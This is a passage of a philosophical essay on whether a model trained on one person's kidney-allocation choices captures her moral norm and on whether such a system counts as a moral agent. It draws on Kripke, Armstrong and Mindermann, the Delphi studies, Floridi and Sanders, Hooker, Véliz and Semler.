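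The interviewees also disagreed about what they would want from an AI. One worried that such systems "don't think like me", a concern that a faithful copy might partly address. Another hoped that a computer would spare them guilt. Others suspected that they were biased, for example towards patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI would be more objective. An exact copy of their choices would reproduce any such bias.

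### Slips, indecision and changes of mind

When Ruth gives a different verdict on the same pair, she may have made a mistake, be undecided, or have changed her mind. Her copy should treat each case differently.

A slip is an answer that a person would take back as soon as someone pointed it out, because she clicked on the wrong patient or read "1 year" as "7 years". The builders should correct it or throw it away. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues showed a window after each choice that asked people to confirm it or go back. On the repeated pairs, people went back less than 2% of the time, which suggests that they rarely clicked on the wrong patient. The window would not have caught people who misread a profile without realizing it.

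Even when Ruth has read everything correctly, she may not know which patient to choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that such indecision comes in two forms. A person is in *conflict* when priorities they hold strongly favour different options, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a thousand strangers or their own mother. They are *indifferent* when nothing they care about favours either option, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person forced to answer may choose arbitrarily in both cases, and the standard models treat both as noise around a near-zero difference between the options' scores. But Ruth might be happy for the copy to toss a coin if she is indifferent, whereas she may want to talk to her colleagues first if she is in conflict. Boerstler and colleagues add that the two patients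 care which of them is chosen even when the decision-maker is indifferent.

The obvious remedy is to let people say that they cannot decide. In tests on simulated people, Flanigan and Si found that such answers could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. The answers help because they show roughly where the person's verdict switches from one patient to the other. The simulation assumes that people report their indecision accurately, which real people may not always do.

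Language models have been poor at reproducing this kind of hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that people who could choose to flip a coin between two patients did so across the whole range of cases, while language models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made little difference. The researchers trained four smaller models on people's decisions, including their coin flips. These models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The most accurate of the four correctly predicted 77% of decisions when the only options were the two patients, and 66% when a coin flip was also allowed, though a third option makes any prediction harder. All these models are now old. The training also pooled everyone's decisions, so a model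 had little chance of learning which people would hesitate over which cases. A copy trained on Ruth's decisions alone might do better, provided she had been allowed to answer "I don't know".

If Ruth has changed her mind, she now thinks that different things matter, or that the same things matter more or less than she used to think. The copy should follow her new verdicts, because the old ones no longer represent her view and an average of the two would represent a view she has never held.

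A person's verdict can also change when her standard has not. Flanigan and Si point out that some priorities concern a series of decisions. Suppose Ruth wants kidneys to reach every part of the city. She might choose A if the last four went to B's district, and B if they went to A's. A copy given only the two profiles would record this as inconsistency, and asking her about more pairs in the same way would not help. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

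### Which changes should the copy follow?

*Moral Change or Noise?* tries to identify the kind of instability in people's choices. The researchers divided the 404 participants by how steadily they answered the repeated pairs and by how well models of their successive sessions agreed. On both measures, 147 participants were steadier than the median and 153 were less steady. Neural networks trained on individuals had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one.

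Much of that gap is unsurprising, since erratic people are hard to predict. Models of the unsteady group also tended to get worse over time, which is more revealing. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. Its errors clearly increased with distance from the training data for three of the four sessions they trained on. If people had merely been answering with a constant amount of noise, the error rate should have stayed level. Either what they cared about was shifting or they were getting more careless.

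People who gave steady answers to the repeated pairs showed a different pattern, relying more heavily on a few features as the sessions went on. *Moral Change or Noise?* offers two explanations. They may have grown tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most, in which case a copy should arguably go by their earlier choices. Or practice may have helped them work out what they thought, in which case it should go by the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices. The researchers conclude that records of choices, even over several sessions, do not show why an individual changed, and that builders need information about people's reasoning.

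Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, make a more radical objection. They were responding to the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, who proposed software that would advise people according to moral principles they had entered themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that this assumes a stable set of values that people do not have. A single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can shift someone's values, and so can the way a situation is described. Liu and colleagues think people construct their values as they need them, so no one could ever enter their "true" values free of bias. They also think this variability is useful, because people have to respond to new situations.

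One reply is that the software can be updated. Liu and colleagues accept that users could revise their principles, but they think it would be hard to tell when a change had happened, and that by the time anyone noticed, the user might already have acted on outdated advice. A copy trained on choices avoids part of this problem, because the builders can retrain it on Ruth's latest verdicts even if she hasn't noticed that her values have shifted.

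They would still have to decide how far back to go. If they used only Ruth's last 20 verdicts, one exhausting week could look like a new conviction. If they used her last 500, older verdicts might outweigh a real change of mind for months. And once the copy has taken over her decisions, she stops producing the verdicts needed to update it.

A copy need not be static, because it can be updated. But neither updating nor the claim that variability is useful settles which changes deserve to be copied. Ruth's choice on a tired afternoon, which she regretted by the evening, was not a useful adaptation, even though people may well need to be flexible.

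Suppose that Ruth favoured patients with dependents for a year, but since March has favoured those who have waited longest. She may have read how long people survive on dialysis and realised that long waits are more dangerous than she had thought, in which case her copy should change too. Or she may be working double shifts and going by the first line on the form, which happens to be waiting time, in which case the copy should stay as it was. The file contains the same verdicts either way, so the hospital would have to ask her why she changed.

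Ruth's answer might not settle the matter. If her brother started dialysis in March, that could have taught her what waiting is like or made her partial to patients who remind her of him, and she may not know which.

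## Does matching someone's verdicts amount to having their norm?

Ruth's verdicts could be perfectly consistent and still fit more than one norm. In a simplified record of sixty choices, every patient she favoured had dependents and was under fifty, and every patient she passed over had no dependents and was fifty or older. Both "favour those with dependents" and "favour those under fifty" fit all sixty choices. In case 61, a 60-year-old woman raising two grandchildren and a 30-year-old man with no dependents need the same kidney. It goes to the woman under the first rule and to the man under the second.

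A copy that uses weights has the same problem. Suppose it gives each patient one weight for having dependents and another for being under fifty. In every recorded pair, one patient has both features and the other has neither, so the gap between their scores is always the sum of the two weights. The builders can't tell from the record how to divide that sum. If the sum is 3, the logistic formula gives each of Ruth's sixty choices a probability of about 0.95, whether the program puts all 3 on dependents, all 3 on age, or 1.5 on each. In case 61, those three programs give the grandmother probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, respectively.

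If Ruth is asked about case 61 and picks the grandmother, her choice rules out the age rule. But "favour those with dependents unless they are over 65" still fits all 61 choices, and so does "favour those with dependents unless their surname begins with Q". The builders could test the first with a 70-year-old grandparent and the second with a Mr Quinn. More cases help, especially if the builders choose pairs on which plausible rules disagree. But however long the record gets, other rules will fit all of it and differ on some pair outside it.

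### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a general version of this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's example. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that they should have answered 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All of the person's earlier sums fit both plus and quus.

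The sceptic's idea is absurd, but it is hard to say which fact refutes it. If the person replies that they learned a general instruction for adding, not just a list of answers, the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction in the same way. Kripke also considers how the person is disposed to answer, how simple the addition hypothesis is, and what the person experiences while adding, and argues that none of these settles what they meant. The problem is not a shortage of evidence, because the sceptic allows the person perfect memory and access to every fact about their mind and behaviour.

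A more realistic version could easily arise on the committee. Suppose Ruth tells the builders that her rule is "favour those with dependents", and every dependent in the record has been a child or an elderly parent. She may never have thought about whether "dependents" includes grandchildren, and her past verdicts fit either answer.

Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". If the sceptic were right, Ruth would have no definite norm either, so the argument cannot show that she has something the copy lacks. It does count against the idea that a norm is just a set of past verdicts. The builders are also in a much worse position than the person in Kripke's example, because they may have only the verdicts.

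### When the person may be wrong

So far, every rule has had to fit every choice. But people make mistakes, and allowing for them makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied programs that watch what someone does and try to work out what that person wants. They call what the person wants a *reward function*, R, and the process that turns it into behaviour a *planner*, p. The planner includes all the person's biases and lapses. The behaviour, π, is what the planner makes of the reward:

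p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work back to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. A reward function is not quite a moral norm, but it plays a similar part here, as the thing that Ruth's verdicts can fall short of. All of these accounts fit her verdicts equally well:

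| What Ruth is after | How she gets from there to a verdict |
|---|---|
| Helping patients with dependents | Reliably, except when she is tired |
| Exactly the verdicts she gives | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She would give these verdicts whatever she wanted |
| The opposite of every verdict she gives | She always picks what she wants least |

On the first account, her choices on tired afternoons are mistakes, and on the second they are exactly what she wanted. Seeing her judge more cases would not show which account is right, because both predict the same verdict on every pair she will ever see. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

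Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when several fit, would count against the first account in the table, the only one that sounds sensible. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could write it out. Running an account's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no account can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three accounts in the table add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum. The sensible account also has to specify when Ruth goes wrong and by how much, and human error is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

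They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. So an account in which Ruth wants to help patients with dependents is about as simple as one in which she wants to harm them and consistently does the opposite of what she wants.

These results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, and they support this with informal arguments. Simplicity is still useful for prediction. It gives the builders a good reason to ignore the rule about surnames beginning with Q, which would change some of the copy's verdicts, but they can't use it to determine which of Ruth's verdicts were mistakes.

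Whether this matters depends on what the copy is for. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either one. Similarly, if the copy only has to predict Ruth's verdicts, its builders can ignore the table. But the table matters if they want the copy to follow her norm where her verdicts depart from it, because the accounts then recommend different patients.

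Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They say we need *normative assumptions* to infer what someone is after from their behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. If Ruth's colleagues take her regret in the evening as a sign that the afternoon's verdict was a mistake, they are relying on an assumption that seems good but didn't come from her verdicts.

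### Is a norm anything more than a set of dispositions?

Someone might reply that Ruth's norm is nothing more than her dispositions to judge, which include what she would say about the grandmother, about Mr Quinn, and about every other pair. On this view, a copy that matched all those dispositions would have her norm.

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on every sum a person could manage and differ only beyond that. This matters less for Ruth's copy, which only has to judge short profiles. His other objection matters more. Dispositions concern what someone will do, whereas what they mean by a word bears on how they ought to use it. Philosophers dispute whether meaning is normative in this way, but a moral norm has to be, since a person's own verdicts can violate it. Ruth is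 disposed to choose badly at the end of a double shift. If her norm were the sum of her dispositions, those bad choices would comply with it.

A defender of dispositions could answer that Ruth is disposed to do more than choose between A and B. She is also disposed to take some verdicts back, to feel that she let a patient down, and to criticise a colleague who lets one down. For Hart, reactions like these mark the "internal point of view" of someone who accepts a rule. A norm might well consist of all these dispositions together. But the silent copy was trained only on the choices between A and B. Even on this theory, which is the most favourable to it, the copy has only some of the dispositions that make up Ruth's norm and lacks the ones that distinguish a norm from a habit.

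The training procedure also treats Ruth's mistakes as data. Random mistakes make the copy's probabilities less extreme, but the copy can learn a regular mistake as though it were part of her view. Suppose that late on Fridays she tends to pick whichever patient comes first on the form, and the record includes the time and the order of the patients. A flexible enough program will learn to do the same.

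Testing makes this problem worse because it rewards a program for copying a person's mistakes. Suppose Ruth judges a hundred new pairs and later takes back eight of her verdicts. A program that always gives her final verdict will match 92 of her original answers, while one that also reproduces her mistakes will match all hundred. By the usual measure, the second program is the better copy, although Ruth would prefer the first.

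The builders could record her second thoughts and train a program to also predict which verdicts she would take back. The program still might not treat any of its own verdicts as mistakes. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes rule-following as seeming both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. The program that applies Ruth's five-year rule is plausibly guided, but it is still unclear whether it has any standard of its own to constrain it. Whether a machine needs such a standard to count as a moral agent is a separate question.

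### Correcting the copy

If copying Ruth's verdicts means copying her mistakes, perhaps the builders should remove them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose doing this for kidney allocation. They begin with a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. and told that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to look at their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

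Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict what a person would say if informed, rational and impartial. They would first survey people about which features should affect who gets a kidney, then train a model on each person's choices. The model would leave out features that people think should not count, such as race and religion. Other features, such as postal code, can carry the same bias indirectly, so the researchers would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients had the same chance of getting a kidney.

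Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct for ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. The idea comes from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To correct for confusion, they would vary how many features they list for each patient. If someone gives a feature great weight when there are nine but not when there are three, the extra detail may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these methods. They also want the surgeon to make the decision and use the model only as an adviser.

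They argue that the corrections impose no outside standard, because most people already accept that ignorance, confusion and bias distort moral judgment, and criticise others for these faults. They compare this to the difference between knowing a language and speaking it on a given occasion, when a speaker may make slips of the tongue that aren't part of the language they know.

A corrected copy still seems to be a copy of Ruth if she misread a patient's waiting time and the copy gives the verdict she would have given on the right figure. The correction brings the copy closer to her norm, though further from her recorded verdict. Other information, such as her brother's dialysis, might change the norm itself, and it isn't obvious that her later view would be what she "really" thought all along.

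Correcting for confusion carries a different risk, because it can remove part of the person's norm. Suppose past crimes matter to Ruth only when the patient also has young children at home. She would then give crimes more weight on the longer profiles, which mention both facts, and an experimenter might mistake this for confusion and correct it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion may be hard to tell apart from a judgment that depends on context.

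Bias is the hardest case, because people disagree about what counts as bias. Ruth may favour parents, and a colleague may say she does so only because she is one. If she accepts the criticism, a copy that no longer favours parents follows her standard better than she did. But if she hears the colleague out and still thinks parents should come first, that copy replaces her view with the colleague's. A survey can't settle whether her preference is a bias by her own standard, since it shows what most people think should count, and she may be in the minority.

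Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer Armstrong and Mindermann by bringing in evidence other than verdicts. They use what people say should count, and they assume that certain influences are distortions even by the standards of the people they affect. That seems a reasonable way to separate a norm from lapses, but it means the corrected copy comes partly from Ruth's choices and partly from the builders' theory of when she goes wrong. A sensible check would be to show her the corrected verdict and the reason for the correction, and see whether she takes back her own verdict.

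### Do norms come as principles?

All of this assumes that something general lies behind Ruth's verdicts. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to look for it: present many moral cases to many people and analyse their judgments for common patterns, which would reveal the values behind them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) takes this method as its basis. Rawls later thought the method was not enough, since people can share a prejudice. On his later view, ethics has to "work from both ends", sometimes changing a principle to fit a judgment and sometimes rejecting a judgment because it conflicts with a principle. He called this *reflective equilibrium*.

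Particularists, the best known of whom is Jonathan Dancy, doubt that the search will find principles. They hold that a fact that favours a choice in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against that choice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give an example from kidney allocation. Many people think that having five or ten children is a reason to give a patient the kidney, but the children might count less, or not at all, if the patient had been convicted of child abuse.

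One can always amend the principle so that dependents count unless the patient has abused them. But if a court later overturns the conviction, the children presumably count again, and the principle needs an exception to its exception. Defenders of principles can reply that the list of exceptions is finite, or that principles need only state what generally matters. W. D. Ross, for instance, named seven basic duties, including fidelity and justice, each of which can be outweighed by others. The example doesn't refute principles of this kind, but they don't determine which patient a program should choose when two duties conflict.

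Something finite seems to guide Ruth, since she can judge patients she has never seen before, but it need not be a sentence that anyone could write down. A neural network also has a finite set of weights, and it can respond to combinations of facts without containing a statable rule. Particularism therefore supports the copy in one way, because if Ruth manages without principles, their absence from the copy is no objection. However, the hospital then cannot check the copy against a stated principle and has to check its verdicts case by case.

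### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, let researchers look for principles in a system trained only on judgments. Its builders trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white Americans working online, so it copied a crowd rather than one person. Users typed in a situation, such as "killing a bear to save a child", and Delphi returned a rating of good, bad or neutral with a short phrase like "it's okay". The early studies of Delphi, from 2021 and 2022, are dated because the model is small and old by current standards, but the question they raised about principles remains.

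Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, reasoned that if Delphi could judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles. A particularist would reject that inference, but the researchers could at least test it. They could not inspect the model's internals, so they adapted questionnaires that psychologists use on people and gave Delphi each statement in several wordings.

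Delphi's answers rated personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. Surveys find roughly the same pattern among young, liberal, highly educated Americans, who are much like the people who supplied most of the judgments Delphi was trained on.

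Fraser and colleagues then used the pattern to predict Delphi's verdicts on longer stories. Since Delphi had rejected harming one person to help others, they expected it to reject pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, but its verdict was "It's ok." It did reject pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, as well as sacrificing one person in all eight other dilemmas they tried. They also expected it to accept five disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, but it classed all five as wrong. It also classed 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad.

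The rule "Never harm one to save many" fitted every relevant answer Delphi gave on the questionnaire but failed on the trolley switch, which is the equivalent of case 61. Delphi may have learned a different rule, say about physical violence, or no rule at all. If a person gave these answers, we could point out the conflict and see which one they took back. Delphi's answers also changed with the wording. It disagreed that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions, and also disagreed that such an action "may be wrong", although anyone who denies the first should accept the second. Fraser and colleagues still called its ethical framework "surprisingly consistent", with some exceptions. That seems a fair description of its tendencies, but it is little evidence that Delphi held principles.

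Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, rejected the whole project of building models that copy people's moral verdicts. They argued that an average of people's judgments is no substitute for a system of ethics. Averaging moral views just gives the common ones, and majorities have been badly wrong, as they were about slavery. This differs from averaging many guesses at the weight of an ox, which can get close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Ethical views develop through debate and dissent, and a model that outputs verdicts leaves no room for either. Talat and colleagues therefore considered such models unsafe at any level of accuracy.

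The complaint about averages has less force against a copy of one person, although a copy of Ruth could still average her good days with her bad ones. The other main objection from Talat and colleagues applies directly to her copy. They rejected the claim by Delphi's builders that the system only described people's moral views, arguing that to output a moral judgment is already to prescribe. If they mean that nobody can predict a judgment without making it, they go too far, since a journalist can predict a jury's verdict without voting on it. But they are right that a prediction easily turns into a prescription. When the screen shows "B", it may mean "Ruth would choose B" or "B should get the kidney". The hospital acts on the second reading, although tests of accuracy support only the first.

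Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched the crowd's labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training. They present it as a model of what certain people think, not a guide to what is right, and they document its biases. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from confusing how the world is with how it ought to be, a problem that worried Talat and colleagues.

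Jiang and colleagues also tried to incorporate general moral principles, the other part of Rawls's method. They built a hybrid that breaks a situation such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's judgment of each, and adds judgments from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The program then searches for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts among all these judgments. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than plain Delphi on morally charged questions that users had devised to trick Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary examples.

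We would expect adding principles to cause some loss of that kind, since a principle that never overruled a verdict would make no difference. But in reflective equilibrium, a person revises their own judgments and principles until they can accept both. In the hybrid, the rules came from Gert and an algorithm settled the conflicts. If the hospital added a rule to Ruth's copy that overruled two of her verdicts in every hundred, the copy would match her record less well. That would not count against the rule if Ruth reviewed those cases and agreed that she had got them wrong.

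## Is a machine that reproduces moral verdicts a moral agent?

Suppose Ruth's copy outputs "B", B gets the kidney, and it later turns out that A should have had it. It isn't obvious that the copy has done wrong, any more than a thermometer does when it gives a false reading. The copy can only have done wrong if it is a moral agent.

Philosophers use the term "moral agent" loosely. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that it can mean a being that has moral obligations, one that people can fairly praise or blame, one that must answer for what it does, or one that handles moral matters competently. A machine can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Ruth's copy, for example, handles pairs of kidney patients fairly competently, but nobody would hold it answerable for its verdicts. Writers on machines also set different conditions for agency. Some look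 only at how a system behaves, while others require it to act for reasons, to have certain mental states, or to have values of its own.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the most lenient conditions for moral agency. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). It is a moral agent if it can also act for good or evil. It needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the result "mind-less morality".

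Suppose the builders trained Ruth's copy last year and have not changed it since. The copy is interactive, because it responds to the profiles that the staff enter. It is not autonomous if it sits idle between cases, although a timer that fetched new pairs each morning might make it autonomous. It is not adaptable, because its weights are fixed and the same two profiles will always produce the same letter. A copy that no longer learns is therefore not an agent on this account, however well it matches Ruth's verdicts.

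Floridi and Sanders add that whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. For example, a copy might keep a tally of where recent kidneys went and favour neglected districts. A clerk who sees only profiles and verdicts might watch it choose A on Monday and B on Thursday from identical pairs, and conclude that its rules had changed. An engineer who can see the tally would find one fixed rule with an extra input. So the copy is adaptable at the clerk's level but not at the engineer's. An ordinary frozen copy would look rigid even to the clerk, so it isn't adaptable at either level.

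If the hospital let the copy retrain itself every night on Ruth's latest verdicts, the copy would probably pass. This seems a strange place to draw the line, because two copies could give identical verdicts for a month and only the one with automatic retraining would be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that the line matters little, because they have separated agency from responsibility. On their view, calling the retrained copy a moral agent means roughly that it is a source of good and harm in its own right, whether or not anyone should blame it.

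Floridi and Sanders also treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the hospital's threshold required never passing over a patient who had waited ten years, a single lapse would make the copy evil, and a single lapse when she was tired would make Ruth evil too. They think the idea is especially informative for software, where the relevant features are numerical, and it does seem better suited to programs than to people.

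In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) objects that we cannot identify something as a moral agent without treating it as a fitting target of praise or blame. She adds that acting without human help is no sign of moral agency, since tornadoes do it too. A tornado presumably can't change the rules by which it moves, so it would fail the full test. But a spam filter that learns would pass, and it would count as a moral agent if it harmed someone, for example by hiding a job offer. The three conditions don't require a system to treat moral considerations differently from any other input.

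In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan borrow the three conditions but change what they mean. Their artificial moral agent takes in information, makes ethical judgments on its own and acts on them in complex and novel situations, without a person steering it in real time. Adaptability here means handling new cases, so a frozen copy can have it. Formosa and Ryan say a neural network trained on ethical data is potentially a moral agent in this sense. Their critics Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins define such a machine as a robot capable of "autonomous moral reasoning". Ruth's copy reaches verdicts unaided, but it does so by adding up points for waiting time and dependents, which is moral reasoning only under a very broad definition.

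The definition of a moral agent affects the dispute over whether anyone should build these machines. One objection is that people want robots to serve them, and keeping a moral agent as a slave would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan reply that a very simple moral agent, such as a car that swerves into whichever lane has fewer pedestrians, would have no important moral status. This reply works because even very simple machines can meet their definition. Ruth's copy might likewise be a moral agent in their sense, although nobody could wrong it or sensibly blame it.

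### Reasons of its own

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) sets a stricter standard. He defines an action as behaviour that we can explain both by its physical causes and by the reasons the agent gives for it. A hiccup has causes but no reasons. If a man holds his breath to stop the hiccups, neurons cause him to do it, but we can also explain it by his belief that this sometimes works. An agent is any being capable of action. A machine can therefore be an agent even if an engineer could predict everything it does, as long as we can also sensibly explain its behaviour by its reasons.

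Hooker imagines a household robot that has stopped washing the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent if they can routinely have exchanges like this.

Nobody could have such an exchange with a copy that gives no reasons. But Hooker doesn't require an agent to state its reasons every time. People can be "exasperatingly inscrutable", he says, and we learn to guess why they do things. Someone could try to guess the basis for the copy's verdicts in a similar way, by altering the profiles. If its verdict flips when they swap the patients' waiting times but stays the same when they swap the dependents, the verdict probably depends on waiting time.

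Still, the copy's verdict could depend on waiting time without the copy taking waiting time as a reason, much as the person in Quinn's example turns on the radio out of a brute disposition. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, have a notation that brings out the difference. They write an action as a conditional, which for Ruth's five-year rule would be

C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

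Here C₁ is "this patient has waited five years or more", C₂ is "the other patient has not", A is "give this patient the kidney", and ∧ means "and". The arrow means that the agent *takes* C₁ and C₂ to be sufficient reason for A. A program might contain the similar-looking line "if C₁ and C₂, output A" without taking anything to be a reason.

For the purposes of their paper, Hooker and Kim say that "the human programmer is the agent", and they ask whether the programmer can ethically put the rule into the machine. This works well for a rule written by hand, but nobody wrote the rule in Ruth's copy. Training set its weights, and Ruth might be appalled to learn that she counts one dependent as much as eight years of life. The copy's rule may therefore not express anyone's reasons. The people at the hospital do have reasons for using the copy, and they can be asked to defend them.

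Hooker also requires an agent's reasons to be coherent, meaning consistent with the assumption that everyone who has the same reasons does the same thing. Hooker and Kim give the example of a man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches away and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons are incoherent. Hooker concludes that such reasons cannot explain the theft as an action, and therefore that all genuine actions and all truly autonomous machines are ethical.

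This last step is hard to accept, because the thief's reasons seem to explain the theft. If unethical behaviour were never action, nobody could act wrongly, and an unethical choice by Ruth would be more like a hiccup than something she did. Hooker accepts part of this conclusion, since he would drop the idea of responsibility and ask which incentives lead people and machines to behave well. But one can agree that agents must act for reasons and still hold that bad reasons count.

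Hooker suggests that engineers might train a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then test those reasons ethically. Suppose the hospital adds a second program that writes a plausible sentence beside each of the copy's verdicts. It isn't clear that this would make the copy an agent. We can check the stated reasons as we would check the household robot's. If the robot says it won't wash the dishes because of rust, but still refuses after the mechanic rustproofs its joints, then rust was not its reason. Similarly, if the sentence reads "B has waited longer" and the copy still picks B after someone swaps the waiting times, the sentence is a rationalisation that doesn't explain the verdict, so it shouldn't count towards agency. The most plausible version of Hooker's account treats the reasons a machine prints as evidence of the reasons it acts on, and altering the profiles can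 also provide evidence.

### Can something that feels nothing be a moral agent?

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, break promises and apologise as people do, but it would feel no pity or guilt. She thinks algorithms are partly like zombies, since they now do some of the things that moral agents do but have no experiences.

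Véliz considers eight philosophical senses of "autonomy" and finds only two that bear on moral agency: governing oneself and responding to reasons. She argues that both require *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry a man's shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. The values of a machine that feels nothing would be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to show their priority.

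That fairly describes a copy that gives each dependent a weight of 0.8 and each year of life a weight of 0.1. Véliz holds that such a copy is not a moral agent and that no improvement in its accuracy would make it one. She also denies that a machine could be an explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, without being a full ethical agent.

Semler lists many other philosophers who hold that consciousness matters. Himma (2009) claims that deliberating and understanding require it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) find it plausible that moral judgment needs some felt quality. They also argue that nobody can program moral deliberation because morality cannot be reduced to rules. Semler reads Johnson (2006) as taking consciousness for granted.

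Semler divides moral agency into four capacities and argues that a being could have each of them without conscious experience. The first is intentional action, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular. Moral concepts need not involve feeling either. Someone who has never been in pain wouldn't know what it is like, but could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for them to know their obligations.

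Semler also divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose a man can get home faster by a route that would injure a bystander. He has to recognize that the injury is morally relevant, count it against taking that route, and be ready to decide differently if the facts change. Feelings often help people do these things but can also mislead them. Semler sees no reason why something without feelings couldn't do all three.

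Semler and Véliz disagree most about the capacity for moral understanding. Véliz grants that we needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks we must know from experience what pain and pleasure are like. Semler doubts that our own experience explains moral understanding. A woman who has been sad may still have little idea of what depression is like, and we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine what its suffering feels like.

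Véliz could answer that we would understand none of this if we had never suffered. Semler admits that the people in her examples all feel something, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes only that those who think some minimal experience is necessary need to explain why. That seems right, but they may be able to explain it, and we have no test case to settle the question.

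Semler has a stronger reply to the argument about rules. If the trouble is that nobody can write morality down, it lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Like the particularists' doubts about principles, the argument matters less for Ruth's copy, which learned from cases. Véliz's related worry, that a program pursues stand-ins for what matters, is harder to avoid. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make anyone cry, and it would then leave children unvaccinated. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but another case would arise that nobody had foreseen.

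Language models have weakened Véliz's 2021 argument that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. People now argue with these models every day, and the models often change their answers. She could reply that, for a model, an argument is just more input, but she would then have to explain why the same isn't true of people, presumably by returning to the claim that models feel nothing.

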